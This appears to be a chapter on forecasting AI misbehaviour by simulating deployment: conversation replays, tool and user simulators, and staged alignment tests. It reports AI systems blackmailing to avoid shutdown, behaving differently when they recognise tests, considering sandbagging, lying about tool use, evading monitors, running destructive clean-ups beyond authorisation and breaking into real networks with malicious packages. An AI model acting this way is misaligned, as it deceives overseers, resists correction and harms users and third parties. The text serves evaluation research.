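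Paired trials are still rare for AI agents that write programs to control robots. Li and colleagues found that most results for these agents come from simulation alone. They also describe a test in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 77 percent of simulated tasks when it could read the full state of the simulation and restart without limit. It solved 30 percent when it had only the robot's sensors and normally couldn't restart. A real robot has to work from its sensors, so the first figure would be a poor guide to real performance even if the simulated physics were perfect.

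## Language models tested on replayed conversations

A chatbot's surroundings consist mostly of text, which the company that runs it can store and reuse, whereas a robot's simulator has to approximate how objects move and slip. OpenAI has begun testing new models on real conversations that people had with an older one, a method it calls *deployment simulation*. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) used this method to forecast how often three of the company's models would misbehave in real use, then compared the forecasts with what happened.

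### From an old conversation to a forecast

Suppose someone asks an older model for a recipe and then asks it to double the quantities. The researchers delete everything after the second request and let the new model reply. Another model, GPT-5 Thinking, grades the reply for each kind of misbehaviour, and the share of replies it flags is the forecast. After the release, the researchers grade a sample of real replies in the same way and compare the two rates.

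The researchers tracked 20 categories. Eleven cover content that OpenAI doesn't allow, such as harassment or help with violence. Most of the other nine are forms of dishonesty, such as inventing a tool's results or claiming to be working in the background. The researchers used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. They excluded business accounts, outside software that uses the models, conversations with attached files, and users who don't allow this use of their data. The forecasts therefore apply to only part of OpenAI's traffic.

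The parts of the test differ in how closely they match real use. The model is the one OpenAI intends to release, so researchers can count how often it lies about its tools without knowing why it does. The requests are also real, but people wrote them weeks or months earlier, in conversation with a different model. Tools are harder to reproduce because a web page or file may have changed since the original conversation, so the researchers have to call the tool again or imitate its response. The software that runs the model can also differ between the test and real use.

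### Which misbehaviours will increase

OpenAI also tests its models on *challenging prompts*, requests from real conversations in which earlier models misbehaved. Models fail on these much more often than in ordinary use because the prompts are chosen to be difficult, but a rise in the failure rate from one model to the next might still predict a rise in real use. Williams and colleagues compared the two methods on nine categories and three releases, a total of 27 predictions.

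| Change in the real rate | Predictions | Replays correct | Challenging prompts correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| By a factor of at least 1.5 | 13 | 12 (92%) | 7 (54%) |
| Smaller | 14 | 8 (57%) | 9 (64%) |

Replays did much better on large changes but no better on small ones. Across all 20 categories, including those without challenging prompts, they correctly predicted 84 percent of the large changes.

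Three of the six misses for challenging prompts concerned extremism. No model produced extremist content in response to those prompts, and the researchers counted the resulting ties as misses. Excluding extremism, replays were right in 9 of 10 cases and challenging prompts in 7, a small difference given so few cases. But the ties are still a weakness of the challenging prompts, because a test that every model passes can't detect a change. The real rate of extremist content rose more than fivefold from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4.

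The researchers predicted whether a rate would rise or fall by comparing a replay of the new model with a replay of the old one. An error that affects both replays equally cancels out in this comparison, but it remains in a forecast of the rate itself.

### How often they will happen

Across 20 categories and three releases, the 60 forecast rates have a correlation of 0.91 with the real rates on a logarithmic scale. On this scale, mistaking 1 for 2 counts as much as mistaking 100 for 200. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a blog post about the study, gives the median error as a factor of 1.5. If the real rate is 10 in 100,000, a forecast with that error would be 15 or about 6.7 in 100,000.

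The correlation is less impressive than it sounds, because some misbehaviours are always much more common than others. GPT-5.4's real rates ranged from about 2 to 322 per 100,000 replies. Anyone who knew GPT-5.2's rates could have predicted much of this variation without a simulation. In the published data for GPT-5.4 alone, the correlation with the real rates is about 0.88 for the forecasts and 0.87 for GPT-5.2's rates.

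The table gives seven of the categories, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
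| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast was furthest off for *calculator hacking*, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. The forecast implied that this behaviour had almost disappeared, but its rate more than tripled, to 21 times the forecast. Anyone who relied on the forecast would have wrongly cleared the model of this behaviour.

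The researchers tested whether their forecasts beat the assumption that nothing would change. If the forecast rate is p, and k of N real replies turn out to contain the misbehaviour, the score is

−[k·ln p + (N − k)·ln(1 − p)]/N

A lower score is better, and a forecast scores best when it equals the rate that actually occurs. The simulation scored better in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average was slightly worse, so the test did not support the claim that it was more accurate overall. A few categories largely determined this result, because the score gives more weight to common misbehaviours. The simulation's worse score on fabricated facts cancelled out its better score on lying about tools, and it also scored worse on calculator hacking.

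Among the 11 categories whose real rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the new rate better than the old rate did in 8. Among the other 9, it did better in only 3. Williams and colleagues suggest that their set-up had a fixed bias, which does the most harm when the true change is small. The success on large changes is encouraging, but nobody knows before a release which rates will change that much, and a large predicted change isn't a reliable sign. The simulation predicted that the rates of fabricated facts and calculator hacking would fall to less than half of GPT-5.2's, but both rose.

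### When the researchers made the forecasts

OpenAI says in the blog post that it "pre-registered" its predictions for GPT-5.4, meaning that it recorded them in advance. According to the paper, the researchers registered two sets of forecasts. They registered the first on March 6, 2026, which they describe as before the release, although OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, is dated March 5. After the release, they made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on April 20. Nobody on the team looked at the real rates until the next day.

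They then found two mistakes in the figures they had checked their forecasts against, both of which had made the simulation look better than it was. The table gives the probability that chance alone would produce a result at least as favourable to the simulation as the one observed.

| Forecasts | Against "nothing changes" | Against challenging prompts |
|---|---|---|
| March | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| April, before anyone saw the real rates | 0.20 | 0.006 |
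| April, with the mistakes corrected | 0.66 | 0.047 |

Williams and colleagues therefore call the forecasts "outcome-blinded" and do not treat the final comparison with challenging prompts as confirmation. They already used that term in the June version of the paper, so the paper and the blog post differed from the start. The blog post's wording is defensible, because the researchers registered the forecasts before seeing the results. But most readers would take it to mean that they registered them before the release, and the forecasts registered in March did not clearly beat either alternative.

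The revision also didn't improve every forecast. OpenAI had estimated in the system card that 46.6 of every 100,000 GPT-5.4 replies would violate its harassment policy. The revised forecast was 36.5, which was further from the measured rate of 63.4.

Challenging prompts were a fairly weak baseline in this comparison, because the researchers converted the results into real rates by fitting a line for each category to data from only three earlier models.

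### Separating the environment from the prompts

A forecast can be wrong because the test environment differs from the real one or because people's requests have changed. Once GPT-5.4 was in use, the researchers could separate these two sources of error by testing it on replays of its own conversations as well as GPT-5.2's.

| Comparison | Source of any difference |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 replayed on its own conversations, and GPT-5.4 in real use | Test environment |
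| GPT-5.4 replayed on GPT-5.2's conversations, and on its own | Prompts |
| GPT-5.4 replayed on GPT-5.2's conversations, and GPT-5.4 in real use | Both |

Suppose a misbehaviour actually occurs 40 times in 100,000 replies. Replaying the model's own conversations gives 20, and replaying older conversations gives 25. The environment has halved the rate, and the older prompts have raised it by a quarter. These errors partly cancel, so the forecast of 25 is too low by a factor of 1.6, compared with a factor of 2 from the environment alone.

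In the study, the environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. This surprised the researchers and is good news for the method, since a company can fix its own software more easily than it can predict what people will ask.

Williams and colleagues mainly suspect the software that generated the replies, rather than the imitated tools. That software differed from the software that serves ChatGPT's users, a mismatch they have since corrected. As with the smart-home agent, both the model and the way it is served have to match real use.

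The error from prompts may not be as small for other releases, because people probably used GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 in much the same way. A single model's misbehaviour rates often varied more from week to week than between successive models. Williams and colleagues conclude that the most recent conversations may give better forecasts than a longer record. But OpenAI also changed the models' standing instructions while each model was in use, which could explain some of the variation.

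A developer can measure the environment's error before a release by replaying the current model on its own conversations. Ship testers similarly use earlier comparisons between scale models and full-size ships to correct their predictions. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports a replay check on GPT-5.5. The median error was a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for other misbehaviour, where some of the errors were too large to be noise.

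That check doesn't replace a comparison with real use after the release. OpenAI could not make that comparison fairly for its GPT-5.5 forecasts because it had changed the simulation too much by then. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) had warned of "significant biases" in those forecasts. It also said that the grader may have wrongly flagged some replies as fabricated because personal details had been removed from the conversations.

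### Imitating an agent's tools

A coding agent may call tools hundreds of times in one task to edit files, run programs or contact other computers, and each result affects what it does next. Running an unreleased model on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had a second language model write the tools' responses. They tried this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex, the company's coding agent.

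The second model, called the tool simulator, could consult the original record of the task, a database of past tool responses, and read-only versions of network services. It also had a copy of the code as it stood at the time. If the agent ran a command that needed nothing outside the code, the tool simulator could run it on the copy and return the actual result, so this part of the environment was concretely similar to the real one. When the agent tried to change something on another computer, the tool simulator had to write a plausible response, which was only abstractly similar to a real one.

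When the new agent makes the same call as the old one, the simulator can repeat the real response from the original record. It can also reproduce a temporary network failure, which is useful because unexpected failures often lead to misbehaviour. The record helps less when the new agent behaves differently from the old one, which is when a developer most needs a forecast.

To test realism, the researchers showed a judge based on GPT-5.4 two continuations of the same task, one real and one simulated, and asked it to pick the real one. The simulated continuation fooled the judge 11.6 percent of the time without the extra information and 49.5 percent of the time with all of it, about what we would expect if the judge were guessing. In a later OpenAI test with GPT-5.6 Sol as both the judge and the agent, the simulated continuation fooled the judge 42 percent of the time. A result near 50 percent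 therefore applies to a particular judge and agent and doesn't prove that the simulation is perfect.

Misbehaviour rates are more direct evidence. When the researchers replayed GPT-5.4 on its own coding tasks, the rates were close to those in real use, and OpenAI describes them as "just about" within the margin of error.

The method has also predicted an increase in serious misbehaviour. In replayed coding tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol rarely took actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking or disabling monitoring systems, but it did so more often than GPT-5.5. When OpenAI monitored its employees' real use of GPT-5.6 Sol, it saw increases of similar size. In one case, a user had authorised the model to delete three virtual machines. It couldn't find them, so it ran a destructive clean-up on three others. The agreement is good evidence for the tool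 simulator, but some of the replayed tasks came from employees' use of an early version of GPT-5.6 Sol itself, so this was an easier test than forecasting from GPT-5.5's tasks alone.

### Replays of public conversations

Researchers outside OpenAI can't see its users' conversations, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Its users got free access to older ChatGPT models and agreed to publication. Williams and colleagues had each of three newer models rewrite the last reply in 100,000 of these conversations. The forecast rates were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations. The WildChat replays also correctly predicted which of two models would do better in a category 64 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

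Outsiders usually can't read a model's full reasoning either. Hiding this reasoning from the grader raised the average error for dishonesty and similar misbehaviour from a factor of 2.5 to a factor of 3.1, a difference that could be due to chance.

Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, added two earlier models and found a correlation of 0.65 between WildChat forecasts and real rates. GPT-5.1's calculator hacking appeared in the replayed conversations at about its real rate, even though people had written them long before that model existed. An advantage of testing the actual model is that calculator hacking could appear without anyone having to include it in the test.

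Overall, though, the errors were about 37 times larger in the six categories most relevant to agents, including calculator hacking, than in the others. WildChat contains few tasks of that type. About two thirds of the sampled conversations had only one or two user messages, and 3 percent consisted of a single greeting. Sheahan and Carroll conclude that outside researchers need newer public collections that include agents' work.

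Sheahan and Carroll also used 10,000 WildChat prompts to compare 15 models from four companies. Eleven of these models had also been ranked using Petri, an Anthropic tool that tests for serious misbehaviour in invented scenarios, and they came out in almost the same order. Sheahan and Carroll don't know whether ordinary conversations reveal something about serious misbehaviour or Petri's overall scores mostly reflect ordinary faults. They also used an OpenAI model as the judge, which may have favoured OpenAI's models.

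### Whether a replay looks like a test

A model may behave differently when it recognises a test, so Williams and colleagues measured how recognisable their replays were as tests. They gave complete conversations to a separate copy of GPT-5.2 and asked it whether each came from real use or a test.

| Source of the conversation | Labelled as a test |
|---|---|
| Real use | 5.4% |
| Replays | 5.1% |
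| Conventional tests | 98.9–100% |

Conventional tests were often recognizable from their format, such as an exam-style question or a request for a file named "solution.py". The real conversations that GPT-5.2 mistook for tests mostly came from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

The researchers also searched the model's reasoning for statements that someone was testing its alignment. They found them in 0.018 percent of real conversations and in 1.2 to 26.8 percent of samples from conventional alignment tests. The rate in replays was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate in real conversations. According to one reply in the online discussion of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tool errors and unexpected file changes can trigger such suspicions in both real use and replays.

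These replays used GPT-5.2's own conversations. When replays are used to forecast how a new model will behave, the earlier replies come from an older model, and the new model might notice that the style isn't its own. The low rates are therefore strong evidence that real requests don't look like tests, but weaker evidence that a new model would never recognise a replay.

### What replays can miss

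Replays are poorly suited to finding very rare failures. If a failure occurs once in 10 million replies, a simulation of a million replies has about a 10 percent chance of containing it. OpenAI doesn't expect its experiments to measure anything rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. It therefore still tests the model with difficult prompts and has people try to make it fail.

An unfamiliar type of misbehaviour can also go unnoticed if no grader looks for it. The researchers therefore run an automated search for new types, which they say would have found calculator hacking before GPT-5.1's release. For GPT-5.4, they searched about 700,000 real conversations and found nothing new. A misbehaviour that occurs once in 35,000 replies would appear about 20 times in that sample, with only a 0.5 percent chance of appearing fewer than 10 times. The researchers conclude that no new type was that common,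 but they assume that the search detects anything that occurs at least 10 times. The evidence for that assumption is thin, because calculator hacking is a single, fairly common behaviour that they already knew about.

Each replay also ends after one reply, so it can't show how a user would react to a bad answer or whether the model would then make things worse. Longer replays need someone or something to play the user, and they didn't meaningfully improve the forecasts in preliminary experiments by Williams and colleagues. If a new model comes with a new tool, old conversations may also contain few requests that would lead the model to use it.

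A forecast can match the rate of lying measured in real use and still be too low if the grader misses lies. For example, a grader that misses half of all lies, both in replays and in real use, might flag 100 per 100,000 replies in each, when the true rate is 200.

For some categories, the grader also has to read the model's reasoning. For instance, it counts a reply as a fabricated fact only if the reasoning indicates that the model knew the statement was untrue. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks in which Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra is less likely to put incriminating information in its reasoning, and when testers told it to evade monitoring, it sometimes succeeded. Some of the fall in flags could therefore be due to the grader having less evidence to read. In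 other tests, Astra respected security limits better than GPT-5.6 Sol, so at least part of the improvement is probably real.

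## Agents tested with simulated users and invented environments

Because replayed conversations end after one reply, developers who want to test a longer exchange usually have a second language model play the user. In τ-bench, a widely used test of customer-service agents, this *simulated user* gets instructions the agent can't see, such as to exchange a keyboard for one with clicky switches. The agent chats with the simulated user, looks up orders and changes them in a database while following the shop's rules. The agent succeeds if its messages contain the information the customer wanted and the database ends up in exactly the right state.

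A simulated user produces text, as a person does, but by a different process, so the similarity is abstract. Nobody fully understands how a language model chooses its words, but the unknown causes inside it are causes of language models' behaviour, not of a customer's, so we can't use it as a black box in place of a sample of customers.

### The same tasks with people

Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, first changed only the simulated user, keeping GPT-4o as the agent on all 115 of τ-bench's retail tasks. The agent succeeded on 67.0 percent of the tasks with Sonnet 3.7 as the user, 67.8 percent with another copy of GPT-4o, 71.3 percent with Kimi-K2-Thinking and 75.9 percent with Sonnet 4.5, a spread of almost 9 points. The spread was much larger in *UserProxyBench* (Jain and Sandhu, 2026), where a newer agent, GPT-5.5, succeeded on between 58.8 and 88.6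 percent of retail tasks, depending on which of seven simulated users it was tested with.

Seshadri and colleagues then replaced the simulated users with people. To choose tasks, they ran each one five times with GPT-4o as both the agent and the simulated user, then took three tasks for each possible number of successes, from zero to five. They recruited about 40 people for each of eight groups and 22 for a ninth. Six groups were American, made up of White speakers of Standard American English and Black speakers of African American Vernacular English, each in three age ranges. The other three were people aged 18 to 34 in India, Kenya and Nigeria. Each person did four of the 18 tasks with the same GPT-4o agent.

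With the American participants, the agent succeeded in 45.2 percent of conversations, compared with 50 percent in simulation. The averages are close because larger errors in opposite directions partly cancelled. On the hardest tasks, where the agent had always failed in simulation, it succeeded with people 30.8 percent of the time. On moderate tasks, where it had succeeded 60 percent of the time in simulation, its success rate with people was 39.0 percent.

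Part of the first error probably comes from how the researchers chose the tasks. An agent that can do a task 20 percent of the time has about a one in three chance of failing it five times in a row (0.8⁵ = 0.33), so the agent could probably do some of the "impossible" tasks occasionally. The selection doesn't explain the error on moderate tasks. GPT-4o averaged 67.8 percent over all the retail tasks, so more simulated runs would more likely have raised the 60 percent than lowered it. But each level had only three tasks, so the exact figures depend heavily on each one.

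The last column of the table gives the average difference between the real and simulated success rates across the six levels.

| Participants | Success rate | Average error of simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard American English, all ages | 50.6% | 11.7 points |
| African American Vernacular English, all ages | 39.4% | 20.3 points |
| Standard American English, 18–34 | 49.2% | 13.0 points |
| African American Vernacular English, 18–34 | 41.0% | 18.9 points |
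| India, 18–34 | 46.2% | 18.9 points |
| Kenya, 18–34 | 43.5% | 15.6 points |
| Nigeria, 18–34 | 43.7% | 17.6 points |

The gap between the two American groups remained after the researchers allowed for age, education, experience with AI and the difficulty of the tasks. Among people over 55 it reached 19 points, although one of those groups had only 22 people. The differences between countries could be due to chance. The American groups differed in race as well as dialect, so the study can't show that dialect alone caused the gap. Whatever the cause, a single simulated success rate can't be right for both groups.

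The simulated users were polite in 39 percent of their messages, compared with 20 percent for human users. They also asked questions about twice as often. The researchers read 45 failed conversations of each kind and judged who was at fault. They blamed the agent alone for 49 percent of the simulated failures and the user alone for 40 percent. In the conversations with human users, they blamed the agent for 24 percent and the user for 62 percent. A developer who studied only the simulated failures would learn little about what happens when a customer misreads something or leaves out a detail.

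Changing the simulated user's instructions reduced the error for some groups and raised it for others. Asking the simulated user to be less polite reduced the average error by 6.2 points for Indian participants but raised it by 2.4 points for speakers of Standard American English. Giving it an Indian name and city reduced the error for Indians by 7.9 points, but the equivalent change for Kenyans raised theirs by 8.6 points.

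The participants also followed written instructions about purchases they had never made. Their misunderstandings and ways of typing were real, but they did not have the motives of someone who wants a refund.

### Customers who make the task easier

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, ran a larger comparison of 451 people and 31 simulated users across 165 retail and airline tasks. Their agent, GPT-5.2, succeeded in 63.6 percent of conversations with people. It succeeded more often with most of the general-purpose models that played customers, at rates of up to 77.8 percent. The researchers call this an "easy mode", in which simulated customers give complete information at once and rarely object when the agent makes a mistake. When GPT-4o played the customer, only 1 percent of its messages were short, compared with 29 percent of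 people's.

This help may not show in the success rate. τ-bench's instructions tell the simulated user to wait until the agent asks for information, but in one of Jain and Sandhu's tests it opened by giving its name and phone number. The simulated user broke its instructions in some way in 24.4 percent of the successful conversations. When the simulated user abandoned its goal, the agent's success rate fell by about 52 points on average. The most common fault was giving information too early, which changed the rate by only 4 points. In successful conversations with users that did this, the agent made about one fewer tool call, so it passed without doing some of the work the task was supposed to test.

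Jain and Sandhu measure whether a simulated user follows its instructions, not whether it resembles a person. Real customers sometimes volunteer their phone numbers, so a simulated user that does this against its instructions can still be acting like a real customer.

A harder simulated user isn't necessarily more realistic. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) describes user simulators trained on real users' messages. Assistants appear to perform worse with these simulators, and the survey concludes that the simulators expose weaknesses that cooperative ones hide. Zhou and colleagues also found lower success rates with four specialised user simulators, but they attributed this to the simulators' difficulty following instructions. One of the four sometimes introduced itself as the customer service agent.

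### Forecasting how hard people will find a task

Researchers can also ask simulated people how a task feels. In *Synthetic TLX* (2026), Kuo, Morris and colleagues had 162 people write emails, shop on a mock website or solve a mystery with a chatbot. Each person then rated the task from 0 to 100 on the six scales of the NASA Task Load Index questionnaire, which include mental demand and frustration. The researchers then tried to forecast these ratings with AI agents.

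Everyone did three versions of one task. The second was more complex than the first; for example, the email had to include more details. The third was badly presented; for example, the website hid product names until the shopper pointed at them.

The researchers gave people and agents the same tasks, used Gemini 3.1 Pro for all the main forecasts, and varied only the instructions. An agent judged the work either as an AI or as an imagined human, and either read the materials or did the task. Forecasts were best when the agent imagined a human and did the task, with a correlation of up to 0.834 between forecast and real ratings. The calculation pooled all six ratings, so some of that correlation probably comes from easy guesses, such as that writing an email tires the mind more than the body.

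The table compares the total ratings, out of 600, with the forecasts from the best method.

| Task | Source | Original | More complex | Badly presented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emails | People | 288 | 318 | 308 |
| Emails | Forecast | 57 | 92 | 112 |
| Shopping | People | 122 | 158 | 201 |
| Shopping | Forecast | 119 | 185 | 150 |
| Chatbot | People | 277 | 345 | 314 |
| Chatbot | Forecast | 102 | 138 | 133 |

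The forecasts were correct that both altered versions were harder than the original. But for emails and shopping, the order of the two altered versions was wrong with all four sets of instructions. The evidence for this error is much stronger for shopping, where shoppers found the bad layout 42 points harder than the other altered version. People's ratings of the two altered email versions differed by only 9 points, which could be chance.

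Kuo and colleagues repeated the email forecasts with Claude Opus 5 and GPT 5.5, using the best method, and the forecasts again reversed the order. They didn't repeat the other two tasks, so we don't know whether the clearer error, on shopping, is specific to Gemini. When the agents explained their shopping ratings, they didn't mention the hidden product names, which may be why they underrated the bad layout. Kuo and colleagues advise using such forecasts to compare a design with its own earlier version, but not to choose between two different changes.

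### Training in an invented world

A language model can also imitate a search engine, a computer terminal or a company's software. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes one that Alibaba's Qwen Team trained to do this on more than 10 million records of agents at work. For the simulated search engine, the team built 1,000 fictional worlds, each around a database of a few hundred invented facts. In a world set in 2030, for instance, 430 people might have moved to Mars, and the simulator would write matching news articles and records. An agent can't answer questions about such a world from memory, so it has to search. It is also less likely to confuse the invented facts with real ones later.

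The team then tested the trained agents on WideSearch, a set of 200 tasks that require filling in tables with information from the real web. The score for individual entries, which reflects both accuracy and completeness, rose from 34.0 to 50.3 for a small model and from 70.1 to 74.0 for a large one. The small model reached only 45.6 when the team trained it with a live search engine instead.

Yet the simulator imitated a search engine poorly. Its results scored 37.8 out of 100 for fidelity to real ones, the lowest of the seven kinds of environment it covers. The team also had it leave full answers out of the search summaries, so that agents had to open the pages. Agents trained this way went from opening 2.5 pages per task to 4, while those trained with the live engine went down to 1.5, because real summaries often contain enough information.

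An environment can be good enough to train an agent in even if it doesn't accurately predict the agent's failure rate, because training depends on which actions work better than others. Suppose an agent finds the answer in 50 percent of simulated tasks if it opens pages and in 10 percent if it doesn't, while the real figures are 80 and 60 percent. Both environments would teach it to open pages. But anyone who used the simulation to forecast the trained agent's failure rate would expect 50 percent, when the real rate would be 20 percent.

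Even for training, the environment has to respond sensibly. The team also trained agents to use software tools in simulation. When the simulation had no detailed instructions about the environment's hidden state and how to respond, the agents' score on one benchmark with real tools fell from 32.4 to 31.5. With those instructions, which also added difficulties such as errors and incomplete results, the score rose to 36.1.

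### Comparing agents in an invented workplace

Comparing agents, like comparing robot controllers, requires less of a simulator than predicting how often they will fail. *OCCUBENCH* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used language models to imitate workplaces such as an emergency department, and tested the same eight agents with each of three simulators.

| Model acting as simulator | Average success of the eight agents |
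|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 67.9% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 63.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 29.3% |

GPT-5.2 was the best of the eight agents but the worst simulator. It added two empty rooms to the emergency department, left a needed specialist off a staff list and refused a return because of a deadline that the task didn't include. Gemini 3 Flash had an advantage over the other simulators because the researchers had also used it to check that the tasks were solvable. The first two simulators agreed on which agent was better in 24 of the 28 pairs. Even GPT-5.2, which would have been useless for estimating a failure rate, ordered 21 of the pairs the same way as Gemini 3 Flash.

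This agreement doesn't show that the rankings are right, since nobody tested the agents in a real emergency department. Two simulators can leave out the same thing, as the two smart-home simulators did with the delay of a lamp. Caban (2026) makes a similar point about graders in *Measurement Without Validity*, where they may agree perfectly about a distorted conversation.

Rankings are also least reliable when the agents are nearly equal, which is when a developer most needs help choosing. In *GAUGE*, Bodhwani, Tran and Wei (2026) had an AI judge score 25 agents' conversations with simulated customers. The judge's ranking correlated at 0.94 with the agents' success at the tasks. But when two agents' success rates were within 10 points, the judge preferred the worse one 31 percent of the time, compared with less than 1 percent when the rates were far apart. This mainly tested the judge, because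 the success rates also came from conversations with simulated customers.

### Validating a simulated user for a purpose

A developer has to decide what counts as success before testing a simulated user. Bodhwani and colleagues asked three people to rate 150 of the conversations. The agent had failed the customer's task in 57.5 percent of the conversations they found satisfactory, almost exactly the failure rate of the whole sample. A simulated user could therefore predict satisfaction perfectly and still give no information about whether the agent had changed the right order.

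To forecast the failure rate, the developer needs real people to do some of the same tasks as the simulated users, with the same agent. The developer should compare the results separately by difficulty and by group of users, since errors that cancel in one mix of tasks may not cancel in another. If the comparison leads to a correction, the developer should test it on new people and on an agent that wasn't used to derive it. The paired trials used for robots could reduce the number of human conversations needed, but only if the same tasks cause trouble with both simulated users and real people.

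To check whether simulated users rank agents correctly, real people have to test several agents. Seshadri and colleagues used only one, so their study can't show whether a ranking would be right. Zhou and colleagues recommend comparing many agents in simulation, then having people do a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the order holds. It makes sense to use most of the human tests on agents that scored about the same in simulation. For training, the simulated user doesn't have to match people closely, as long as the trained agent does better with real people than it did before.

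Measures of a simulated user's quality also need checking. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, gave simulated users ten kinds of fault, such as approving broken work or favouring one agent. Of the four existing sets of measures they tested, none detected more than six of the faults, and none detected the favouritism, although it changed the agents' ranks. The researchers' own measures detected all ten, but this is weaker evidence because they designed both the faults and the measures.

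They also compared six simulated users with the people in 351 real work sessions. One simulated user produced the ranking of agents closest to a reference ranking, but a different one behaved most like the people. A developer has reason to prefer the first if they only want to choose an agent, and the second if they want to know how users will react to a mistake.

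## Staged tests of misbehaviour that the model may recognise

Parke's example of digital organisms that did worse in a test comes from Avida, a computer program in which small self-copying programs mutate and compete. An organism that performs certain tasks runs faster and so makes more copies of itself. The computer scientist Charles Ofria wanted to study how organisms adapt to harmful mutations when useful ones are removed. Whenever a mutation occurred, his system paused and measured how fast the mutant copied itself in a separate test environment. If the mutant was faster than its parent, the system deleted it. Copying rates stayed level for a while and then began to rise.

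The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and some organisms had evolved to stop copying themselves when they met those inputs. They passed the test and then copied themselves quickly in the main environment. Ofria then gave the test environment the same random mix of inputs as the main one. Some organisms evolved to perform the tasks only some of the time, and a mutant that performed them half the time had a 50 percent chance of passing the test. Finally, he tracked copying rates along each line of descent and deleted any organism that would have copied itself faster than its ancestors.

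Ofria deleted the Avida organisms that copied themselves quickly in the test, which gave an advantage to any that behaved differently there, even though none of them knew what a test was. Unlike a wing, an AI model may also respond to being tested. Developers change or discard models according to how they behave in tests, and a language model can pick up signs of a test from the text it reads. Its behaviour in the test might then differ from its behaviour in real use, even if the test's users, tools and files were otherwise perfect copies of the real ones.

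### A fictional job and a chance to do harm

Ordinary conversations rarely give a model the opportunity for serious misconduct, so replaying them reveals little about such misconduct. Testers therefore stage the opportunity by giving the model a fictional job, a reason to misbehave and the means to do so, and by imitating everyone else involved.

In 2025 Anthropic tested its model Claude Opus 4 in a simulated company. The model could read internal emails, which suggested that the company was about to shut it down and that an executive was having an affair. In one run it threatened to reveal the affair. The Jerusalem Post reported that the rate of blackmail and similar misconduct reached 96 percent, and that misconduct was most likely when the model faced replacement or a conflict between its goals. Models from other developers behaved similarly. Anthropic also staged scenarios involving corporate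 espionage and murder.

The 96 percent rate comes from a story written to make blackmail tempting and easy. It shows that the model could choose blackmail, but we can't use it to estimate how often the model would do so at work, because nobody knows how often a real company would put the model in that position.

Anthropic has since reported substantial progress on the original blackmail tests. Newer models may be less willing to blackmail anyone, and they may also be better at recognising this scenario, which many people have now described online.

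### Recognition and its effect on behaviour

Models can often recognise a test when asked to. GPT-5.2, for example, correctly labelled nearly all of OpenAI's conventional tests and rarely mistook replayed conversations for tests. But recognising a test doesn't necessarily change how a model behaves.

In one version of the blackmail scenario, Anthropic's researchers told Claude Opus 4 to decide first whether the situation was real. The model blackmailed in 55.1 percent of the runs where it said the situation was real and in 6.5 percent of the runs where it said the situation was a test.

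Let r be the share of test runs in which a model recognises the test, h₁ the rate of harm in those runs, and h₀ the rate in the others. The test then measures

r·h₁ + (1 − r)·h₀

If real use never looks like a test to the model, the rate of misbehaviour in real use is h₀. Suppose a model with Opus 4's two rates recognises 80 percent of its tests. The measured rate is then 0.8 × 6.5 + 0.2 × 55.1, or about 16 percent, while the rate in the same situation in real use is 55 percent. If h₁ and h₀ were equal, the measured rate would match the rate in real use even if the model recognised every test.

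This calculation assumes that the model's judgement caused the difference. But Opus 4 sorted the runs itself, so the ones it classified as real may also have differed from the others in some other way. To measure the effect properly, researchers have to change only the evidence about whether the situation is real and see whether the behaviour changes.

A model that considers gaming a test may still not do it. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, cite a case in which OpenAI's o3 considered doing badly on a test of its abilities and then answered honestly. Someone who saw only the score would not have known that o3 had considered doing badly. Kirgis and colleagues therefore want testers to study the full record of what an agent wrote and did. Such records are useful, but what a model writes about its situation can also mislead.

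### Real networks that a model called simulated

Some of the best evidence about the effect of such beliefs comes from accidents. In September 2026 Anthropic published an analysis of four incidents in which Claude models had broken into other organisations' systems while being tested on hacking. Each model had to find secret data, called a flag, in a fictional network. Each was told it had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. The models might therefore mistake a real setting for a simulated one, which is the reverse of the usual problem.

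In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a package containing harmful code on PyPI, the public site where programmers get most of their Python software. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used credentials that one of them leaked to get into a security company's database. The model repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation.

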